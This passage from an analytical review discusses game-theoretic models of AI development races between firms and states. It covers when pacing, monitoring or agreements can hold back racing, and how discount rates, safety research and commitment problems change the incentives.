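In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, θ is 10% and a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period. If only the leader does research, transformative AI is 25 periods away on average. The pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect disappears if the cost of losing the race falls from 4 to 1 per period. The laggard then accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has too little to fear from a race.

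A distant finish helps here too, because a low θ is one of the conditions for the Goldilocks effect. The laggard gives up its chance of winning in return for a stream of shared technology, which is worth little if the next discovery may end the race. A long expected race also makes secret research less tempting. In some cases where the leader cannot monitor the laggard at all, the laggard still complies because a win is too remote to justify the cost of secret research.

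Their analysis of cash payments to a laggard that stays out of the race shows that an agreement can unravel even when nobody knows the date of the last round, because the players can foresee the gap between them widening. The leader would stop paying once the gap grew wide enough, so the laggard would start racing just before then, the leader would stop paying just before that, and so on back to the beginning. Rapid progress makes the problem worse because the laggard can be more confident about when the gap will widen. If discoveries are rare enough, payments can still work.

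### Waiting to learn

A state that has a new technology may hold it back until it knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models this choice. Two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. Deployment may win the contest, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states, but at the third level it succeeds without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the contest lowers the loser's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

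Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait, one of them eventually reaches the third level and wins, so each expects to lose e/2. Deploying the weaker version ends the contest with probability h, and this includes a probability d of disaster. A state then avoids the expected loss of e/2 in the cases where its attempt ends the contest, but it accepts the risk d. Waiting is at least as good if

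$$d\;\ge\;\frac{h\,e}{2}.$$

With h = 14% and d = 1%, both can wait if e is at most about 0.14, but neither will wait if e is 0.5.

This condition does not depend on how fast the states learn. Payoffs are not discounted over time, so a state that expects the safe version in twenty years has the same reason to wait as one that expects it in two. The only reason to hurry is that the rival may finish first. Stafford and colleagues also look only for Markov perfect equilibria, in which choices depend on the current positions in the race and not on how the states reached them, which rules out any agreement enforced by retaliation.

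A small gap can be safer than a larger one in this model. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a real chance of winning, the laggard deploys before it understands what it has built. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version more safely. The laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing.

Safety research can backfire for a related reason. In an example with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger, since both states would already be deploying as aggressively as they can.

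### What short timelines change

People who expect AGI soon have "short timelines". In Abraham and colleagues' model this means a low p, and a change of belief can end an agreement even if the technology hasn't changed. Whether the agreement survives depends on the number of rounds left, so it matters how quickly the countries can respond to each other. If a round is a year, the threshold of 0.4 in the example corresponds to an average wait of 20 months for AGI. If the countries could observe and respond to each other every quarter, with a quarter of the yearly returns in each, the agreement would survive until AGI was about five months away on average.

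Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same view of p. If one instead expected AGI in ten rounds and the other in little more than one, the second would accelerate at once. The first, if it foresaw this, would accelerate too, because being the only one at baseline is the worst position. The shorter estimate therefore decides the outcome, even if the country doesn't actually hold it, as long as its rival believes it does. Stafford and Trager warn that talk of an inevitable, cutthroat race could be self-fulfilling, and this is one way it could happen.

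In Han and colleagues' model, players respond to payoffs already earned, so only the true length of the race matters, not what they believe about it. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to know whether the end is near or distant, but not the exact date, and leave the influence of rhetoric about timelines to later work.

Short timelines do not always favour racing, even among players who calculate. As p approaches zero, the condition for keeping the agreement in Abraham and colleagues' model reduces to

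$$c\;>\;\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B).$$

The loss from a dangerous AGI must exceed what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, which is 1.6 in the example. If c is 2 instead of 1, mutual baseline development is an equilibrium at every value of p. This holds even if both countries know the exact round in which AGI will arrive, because accelerating before then would gain a country half a point but lead to a race that loses it 2 points at the end. An argument for racing based on short timelines therefore also needs the premise that the prize is worth the added danger. A country that rejects this premise would still accelerate if it expected its rival to, so it would need a way to check that the rival was holding back.

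## Patience when faster development raises a shared danger

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, acceleration makes AGI more dangerous, but the danger comes only when AGI arrives. If fast development instead raises the risk of disaster immediately, and a disaster ends everyone's profits, then caring about later profits may be a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh examine when this would lead two firms that care only about profit to hold back without a regulator.

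### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 regardless of what the firms do. Let D be the more capable firm's capability minus the threshold. There is no danger while D is zero or negative. When D is positive, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ(D), which stays level or rises as D grows.

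Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i=e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},\qquad \alpha>\beta>0.$$

Each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both develop at speed g. The discount rate r must exceed α − β, because otherwise an endless race without disasters would have infinite value.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the *racing profile*, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the *pacing profile*, a firm's speed depends on its position:

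- Firms that are tied on the threshold develop at speed g, so they stay on it and face no danger.
- Firms that are tied below the threshold race up to it.
- Firms that are tied above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile. In that case they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader races to a distance of its choosing and then waits, or races forever if waiting would cost it too much.

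Neither plan punishes past behavior, so Fudenberg and Koh can ask whether each is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

### When slowing down pays

The hazard may rise throughout a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. If R is the value of racing forever from a tie on the threshold, per unit of the firm's starting profit, then

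$$\lambda^{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{R}-(r-\alpha+\beta).$$

This is also an average of the hazard rates the firms face over time, weighted by how much each date contributes to a firm's payoff.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem has two cutoffs for the effective hazard, each equal to the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. If its rival slows too, growth falls from α − β to g(α − β), a loss of (1 − g)(α − β). If a leader slows alone, its growth falls to gα − β, a larger loss of (1 − g)α.

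| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is permanent pacing from the threshold an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | yes | no |
| Between the two cutoffs, or equal to either | yes | yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | no | yes |

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold slows down until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

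The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so racing and pacing can both be equilibria only because each firm's progress hurts the other. When the hazard is constant, a higher β lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. If β is close to α, most of what a firm gains by advancing comes at its rival's expense, so the two firms gain little by racing together and a small hazard is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, though racing remains one too.

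### What patience changes

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. A patient firm puts more weight on the later stages of a race, when the danger is greatest, so its effective hazard is higher.

Their linear example shows how large the effect can be. The hazard is κD with κ about 6.41, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In a race, D grows by 0.5 per unit of time, and the value of racing is

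$$R=\int_0^\infty e^{-(r-1)t-\kappa t^2/4}\,dt.$$

Pacing is worth 1/(r − 0.5). Fudenberg and Koh use r = 3, and the same formulas give the other two rows.

| Discount rate r | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.33 | racing only |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.90 | racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.568 | 1.000 | 1.26 | pacing only |

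The changes occur at discount rates of about 6.5 and 2.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is a decade, the three rates are 100%, 30% and 15% a year, and the profits of two racing firms grow by 10% a year. If one unit is a year, all these rates are ten times as high.

In this example, a race has an even chance of ending in disaster by time 0.66. A firm with r = 10 weights a payoff at that date at about 0.1%, so most of what it cares about comes before the danger becomes serious. A firm with r = 1.5 weights it at 37%.

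Patience has no such effect if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the effective hazard is 0.9 at every discount rate, and racing and pacing are both equilibria in all three rows. A patient firm cares more about both the later danger and the later profit growth it would lose by slowing down, and the two effects cancel. Whether patient firms are safer therefore depends on whether the danger grows as systems get further ahead of safety research or comes mostly from being ahead at all.

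Pacing also has to start in time, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. At r = 3 in the linear example, tied firms would still choose to pause at any distance up to about 0.65, because racing on would be even worse for them. Near that limit, safety would take 1.3 units of time to catch up, and the firms would have only a 7% chance of surviving the wait.

### What threats can and cannot add

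These equilibria leave out retaliation, but Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to any past event. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing from the threshold exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This is the same condition as the lower cutoff, so here the threat of a permanent race adds nothing to what the more forgiving pacing profile already achieves. When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the firms don't need the threat, which isn't credible from every position because a leader would rather slow down than race forever.

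At low hazard, no threat or promise helps if the firms are also impatient enough. The added condition is

$$r+\lambda^{\text{eff}}>\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

The right side is 5 in the linear example. At r = 10 the left side is 10.33, so racing forever is the only subgame-perfect outcome for firms that start on the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, which applies to every subgame-perfect equilibrium if r is above α and g is above one half. A firm can always pause by itself, and its rival has some interest in avoiding a disaster because it would lose its own profits. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. No equilibrium can give a firm less than that, so none can have so much early danger that average profits would fall below the minimum. If the guarantee is no better than the payoff from racing,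 the limit equals the risk of a full race and excludes nothing.

Very patient firms may have better options than pacing, and these can be more dangerous. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.8 above the threshold and r is 1.1, with α, β and g as before. The firms could take turns racing while the other waits, and threaten a permanent race if either departs from this pattern. Each would get more than 10 per unit of starting profit, compared with 1.7 from pacing. This works if r + λ is less than α, because a firm's profits then grow fast enough during its own turn to outweigh both discounting and the risk of disaster. The exponential profit function matters here because it makes a large lead worth far more to the leader than it costs the follower. Still, the example shows that patience can make a risky agreement possible even when it leaves the two cutoffs unchanged.

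### When a rival's progress is hidden

AI companies have systems they haven't released to the public. In an extension of the model, a firm keeps each new capability hidden for a fixed lag L before deploying it, and the capability affects profits and risk only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival can't close if both race from then on.

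Pacing cannot be sustained at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can be sustained at every lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, pacing can be sustained up to some maximum lag, provided that the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α. The linear hazard in the earlier example has no upper limit, so the next example uses a constant hazard of 0.8.

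| Discount rate r | Longest lag | In years, if the time unit is a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 8.2 |

Patience matters a good deal here, even though the hazard is constant and patience wouldn't affect the cutoffs. A violator gains now and faces its rival's response later, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where care survived as long as δ<sup>L</sup> stayed above a fixed threshold. A similar rule of thumb works reasonably well here, since a payoff at the end of the longest tolerable lag has a weight between 0.29 and 0.39 at all three discount rates.

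Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as METR access to their research. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so an evaluator can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it. They may also overstate the incentive to cheat by assuming that a model is dangerous only once deployed. If an undeployed model could cause a disaster, a violator would face the added risk before earning anything from the model.

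*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a similar conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does, but does not want to stop first. Racing forever is self-enforcing if the firms monitor each other slowly, but if they monitor each other quickly enough, they stop in finite time in every equilibrium. Faster monitoring lets a rival respond sooner to a firm that stops first, but when each firm suspects that the other may never stop, it can also make waiting for the other to stop first more tempting.

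### How much of the pressure is impatience

A firm may race because it is impatient, because others bear part of the risk it creates, or because it wants to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) estimates the size of each force in a calibrated model.

Three labs go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Faster research brings the end of the takeoff closer but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If there isn't one, each lab receives a payoff at the end of its takeoff, and one of them also wins a prize. A lab's odds of winning the prize rise by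 a factor of e<sup>κ</sup> with each month of head start. (This κ has nothing to do with the hazard slope in Fudenberg and Koh's example.)

Suppose a lab considers delaying its arrival by a month. Discounting costs it r, and the lower odds of winning cost it κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. In return the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, but each lab accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only one Nth of what a delay by all the labs would remove. The labs therefore stop slowing down when a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the cumulative hazard by

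$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule would delay all the labs together without changing any lab's odds of winning. Slowing down further would be worthwhile until the reduction had fallen to r. In Gan's main calibration, N is 3, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half.

| Reason to refuse another month of delay | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard that the lab does not count | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
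| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | | about 8.3% |

The labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, the share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

Greater patience would do little by itself. If the labs didn't discount at all, the first two rows would be zero and the total would still be 7.5%. Gan's other calibrations imply that the labs would then spend between 25% and 50% of their computing power on research, with a chance of catastrophe between 66% and 75%. Without any contest, impatience would produce the same race only if r were 2.75% a month, or 33% a year.

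The contest looks less dominant when measured by the chance of catastrophe. Removing it while the labs still ignore two thirds of the hazard lowers that chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if the labs first count all the hazard their own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Gan therefore also reports the average over both orders.

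| | If full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe | If it carries a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| How much of the gap closes if the contest is the first force to go | 91% | 69% |
| How much closes if it goes after the uncounted hazard | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Impatience could explain more of the labs' speed in the less dangerous case. There, racing labs stop slowing down when another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 1.7%, so a discount rate of about 7% a year would be enough to make labs develop just as fast without competing.

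None of these numbers was measured at real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% on research. Gan then sets κ to produce that 50%, so the contest accounts for whatever part of it the other two forces can't explain. The result is also sensitive to κ. With κ at half that value, labs spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium.

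### When safety research responds

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that keep to the threshold can then develop faster. In their linear example, racing remains an equilibrium for some hazards even if safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop.

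In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the hazard at every level of capability, and better safety research makes labs race faster. If a month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs then gain less from another month of delay, so they increase their research share from 50% to 61% and the risk falls only to 66%. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it could reduce the risk without slowing the race.

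The two models give different results because they represent safety differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's, danger disappears once safety catches up, so with faster safety progress labs give up less to be completely safe. In Gan's, safety research reduces the danger but never eliminates it, so progress makes speed less harmful. Both results depend on safety research continuing during a slowdown. If no safety knowledge accumulated, slowing down in Gan's model would only prolong the labs' exposure to risky systems, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require it. The case for pacing would also be weaker if researchers needed more capable models to make progress on safety.

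### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem covers only two firms, but the reasoning behind their cutoffs suggests what a third might change. If each rival lowered a firm's profits at the same rate β, each firm's profits would grow at α − 2β when all three raced. That rate is zero in the linear example, so the firms would gain nothing by racing together, and any danger would be a reason to pace together. A leader that slowed alone would still give up (1 − g)α. Racing would therefore still be an equilibrium over some range of hazards, and more firms would have to trust one another to avoid it.

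In Gan's model, each lab devotes 11% of its computing power to capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's hazard at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own hazard, each lab's research share can fall as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

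How rivals respond to a single firm's restraint is less clear. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to slower development, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's calibration, if one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the response depends on the equilibrium, and a rival following the racing profile doesn't respond at all.

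### When nobody knows the hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know and agree on how dangerous each level of capability is. In the linear example at r = 3, pacing is an equilibrium if the slope κ is at least 2.9, and racing is an equilibrium if κ is at most about 7.5. At the actual slope of 6.41, two firms that understood the danger could pace together. A firm that believed the slope was less than 2.9 would expect to do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Underestimating the danger by a little more than half could therefore prevent pacing, even if the firm was as patient as its rival.

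Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a related problem in which a regulator wants to limit both the monthly hazard and the length of the delay but doesn't know how productive safety research will be. Meeting the hazard limit requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge before the deadline, so the regulator can guarantee both limits only if it can rule out very low productivity. Otherwise, it must choose which one to guarantee. A firm deciding how long to pause would face the same choice.

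### If a disaster costs more than lost profits

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

A small extra loss from disaster can make even very impatient firms prefer pacing to racing. At r = 10 in the linear example, racing is worth less than 2% more than pacing. Both firms would prefer pacing if each also lost a fixed amount when disaster struck, equal to what it earns in about 0.064 units of time at its starting rate of profit. If the unit of time is a decade, these firms discount the future at 100% a year, and the loss is about eight months' profit. A fine could not impose this loss on a firm that the disaster had already bankrupted, so the people who run the firm would have to bear it themselves.

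Gan's common rule also leaves out harm to anyone but the labs, because it sets the pace that maximizes their joint payoff. That pace is already far slower than the one they choose when racing. Counting everyone else's losses from a catastrophe would strengthen the case for delay, but counting what customers lose by waiting for better products would weaken it.

Even a firm that fully accounted for its own losses might race. UChicago News quotes Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers behind the model it describes, on why firms might continue even after the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative. If rivals will go ahead regardless, a firm that stops gives up its chance of the prize but remains exposed to the catastrophe.

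## When caring about the future favours racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's linear example, patience favours pacing because the worst of the danger comes late in a race. The prize may come late as well. If the winner of an AI race would dominate its rivals for a century, a government that cares about the whole century has more to gain from winning than one that cares only about the next five years. It may therefore have more reason to race. This argument needs five premises:

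1. Winning brings an advantage that lasts.
2. Racing now raises a player's chance of winning, and waiting would forfeit part of that chance.
3. The cost of racing comes early and then stops.
4. Nobody can trust a rival's promise about what it will do once it is stronger, so a deal is no substitute for winning.
5. Racing adds little to the chance of a loss that lasts as long as the prize.

Economists and political scientists developed the first four to explain wars between states. The fifth matters more for AI, where the winner may be destroyed along with everyone else.

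### Fighting now to settle later shares

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that rational states may go to war even when neither is mistaken about the other. A peaceful settlement divides what is available today, but by settling, each side gives up the chance to win a permanent advantage through war. If doing better than a rival today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of that advantage compound. War then becomes more likely as states value the future more. Experimenters have since tested this prediction with people.

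An invented example shows why. Two states share 10 points a year. Each spends 2 on arms to deter the other, which leaves each with 3. A war would destroy this year's 10 points, but from next year the winner would get all 10 and have nobody to arm against. At even odds, each state expects 5 a year after a war. Fighting is better if

$$\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}>\frac{3}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta>0.6.$$

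In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, δ had to be at least 0.5 for restraint to last. Here it must be no higher than 0.6.

Both states would do better still if they disarmed and took 5 points each without a war, but a state that disarmed first would be easy to conquer. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) treats the cost of deterrence as a distinct cause of war. States may fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A government that expected to spend decades watching a rival's data centres might reason the same way about an AI race.

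### Promises a stronger rival would break

War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a deal that both want, which is called a *commitment problem*.

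Suppose states A and B again have 10 points a year to divide. A would win a war with probability 60%, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of the total. A therefore expects 4.8 a year from fighting, and B expects 3.2. Any division that gives A between 4.8 and 6.8 is at least as good for both as fighting. They therefore have no reason to fight as long as their strengths stay the same.

Now suppose B is about to acquire a much more capable AI system that will cut A's chance of winning a war to 20% starting next year. Fighting would then give A only 1.6 points a year, and B would have no reason to offer more. Both sides would like B to guarantee A a larger share now, but Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know such a guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The most B can credibly offer is all 10 points this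 year and 1.6 a year after that.

| A's discount factor δ | Value to A of fighting now | Value to A of the best credible deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.9 | 48.0 | 24.4 |

At δ = 0.5, A is impatient enough to take the deal, while a patient A fights. At δ = 0.9, the deal would be worth only 42.4 to A, even if B later let A keep everything the two saved by avoiding war.

The more patient states are, the slower a shift in power must be for them to stay at peace. If A's chance fell from 60% to 20% in equal steps over six years, B could keep the peace at δ = 0.9 by giving A 9.6 of the 10 points in the first year and somewhat less in each later year of the shift. At δ = 0.99, B would have to give A about 58 points in the first year, more than the 10 available.

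Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power link several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. One is preventive war, as in this example. Another is a pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a state in this position must either strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent. A third is bargaining over something that affects future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A concession makes the adversary stronger, which leads to further demands. Advanced AI chips also affect future strength, so a country that gives them up in one bargain will be weaker in the next.

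Better information does not necessarily prevent such conflicts. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it realised it could not accept what would satisfy him. Inspectors in an AI agreement face a similar limit, because they can find out what a rival is doing now but not what it will do after it has pulled ahead, which is what the other side fears.

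Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that this theory is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is destroyed. The same objection applies to racing. If the loser can catch up later, the winner will face the same rival and the same problem after having already spent resources on one race.

### A permanent prize and a permanent loss

*Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts AI with overfishing, where taking a longer view can lead rivals to show restraint. Overfishing eventually leaves nothing to catch, so the reward for cheating shrinks. A lead in AI doesn't lose its value this way, and the essay concludes that no change of time horizon removes the temptation to race. If the lead is permanent, a longer horizon can even increase the temptation.

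Suppose racing raises a developer's chance of a permanent gain of 1 point a year by 20 percentage points. It also raises the chance of a disaster that permanently costs 2 points a year, by q. Racing costs 1 point once. Its net value is

$$\frac{0.2\times 1-2q}{r}-1.$$

| Added chance of disaster (q) | Net value at r = 5% | Net value at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 10 points | −1.0 | −1.0 |
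| 12 points | −1.8 | −1.2 |

In the first row, the permanent effects add up to an expected gain of 0.1 a year. That is worth 2 points today to the patient developer, enough to cover the cost of racing, but only half a point to the impatient one. In the last row, the permanent effects add up to a loss of 0.04 a year, so racing is bad for both developers and worse for the patient one, who gives more weight to permanent losses as well as permanent gains.

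Misjudging the risk also matters more for the patient developer. Each extra percentage point of disaster risk lowers the value of racing by 0.4 at a discount rate of 5%, but by only 0.1 at 20%. Two patient governments with slightly different estimates of the danger could therefore disagree much more about the value of racing than two impatient ones.

These figures apply when one developer decides whether to race and its rival holds back. Suppose instead that both can race, that one developer's gain in its chance of the prize is the other's loss, and that each one that races adds q = 5 points to the risk of disaster. If both race, neither has a better chance of the prize than if both had held back, but both bear the cost of racing and the risk of disaster is 10 points higher.

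| A's choice, then B's | Value to A at r = 5% | Value to A at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race, hold back | +1 | −0.5 |
| Hold back, race | −6 | −1.5 |
| Race, race | −5 | −2 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so two patient developers both race and lose 5 points each. Two impatient developers hold back because the prize is too distant to justify racing. The patient developers would gain the most from a binding agreement, but would also have the most reason to break a non-binding one.

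### A long future makes the terms matter more

Even if rivals could enforce an agreement, they would still have to settle on its terms. In negotiating a limit on AI development, one side might want to freeze capabilities now to preserve its lead, while the other might want to catch up first. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that patience makes agreements easier to enforce but makes bargaining over their terms harder.

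In his model, two states must choose between two deals that divide 1 point a year. State 1 gets *x* from the deal it prefers and *y* from the other, and state 2 gets the rest. Each state holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and while they hold out, states 1 and 2 lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ points a year. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger, in which a state that cheats gets *a* points a year until the other detects the breach.

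The longest detection delay that a deal can survive is proportional to 1/r, so patient states can tolerate slower inspection. But the prize for holding out is the present value of the better terms, (x − y)/r, which also grows as r falls. If the states do not settle immediately, the expected time until agreement is

$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

The table uses invented values of x = 0.7, y = 0.3, a = 1.5 and costs of 0.1 for each state.

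| Discount rate r | Longest detection delay at which either deal holds | Expected time until agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 5.8 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 29 years | 50 years |

The delay is especially worrying if racing continues during the talks. Suppose racing carries a 2% chance a year of a disaster that ends all future payoffs, and that an agreement would remove this danger. This gives the states another reason to settle, so they give in sooner than in the table. Extending Fearon's calculation in this way gives a 4% chance of disaster before agreement when r = 20%, 13% when r = 5% and 29% when r = 1%.

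Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one state gives in at once, so patience does not make delay inevitable. He acknowledges that real negotiators can usually divide the benefits in more than two ways, but adds that the need to build support at home may make new offers difficult. He argues that the model may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories concerned only with enforcement.

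A temporary agreement might be easier to reach because less depends on its terms. But it would be harder to enforce near its end, when the parties would have little future cooperation left to lose. Negotiators who expect no agreement to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon therefore warns that the negotiations we observe are likely to be those where enforcement was feasible, which can make bargaining look like a larger obstacle than enforcement.

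### Tan's suicide region

In the two-developer example, each developer's decision to race adds to the danger. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers a race in which a player expects the same danger whether it acts or leaves its rival to act. Two states can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so ends the game. The value of AGI, V, changes randomly over time. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. If it is safe, the state that deployed gets a share 1 − S of V and the other gets S. This gives the following payoffs:

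$$\text{Leader}=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,$$

$$\text{Follower}=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore drops out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better once V exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

For deployment to have a positive expected value, V must exceed a different threshold, which does depend on D:

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

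Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A state in this region would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. For example, if I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and S = 0, the region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. At V = 4, the leader expects a payoff of −1.8 and the follower expects −4. Doubling D would make both much worse off without giving either a reason to wait.

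Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI game, holding back does not protect a state if its rival deploys.

A state's confidence in its own safety work can push it to race. If it believes that its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1. When a disaster means a loss of 20, that reduction is worth 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and notes that it grows with D, the loss from disaster, so a smaller disaster that persuaded states of the danger could speed up the race.

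The discount rate does not appear in either threshold. In Tan's model, it affects how fast V is expected to grow, and so when V might reach a threshold. But V and D are already total values as of the day of deployment. Patience matters if V and D represent lasting streams. Suppose AGI would add 0.2 points a year and a disaster would subtract 1 point a year, both forever.

| Discount rate r | V | D | Leader | Follower |
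|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 20 | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

At a discount rate of 20%, each state does better by following than by leading, so neither has a reason to move first. At 5%, each would rather lead than follow. The disaster still cancels out of the comparison, so each state weighs a lasting prize against a one-time cost, and a lower discount rate raises the present value of the prize.

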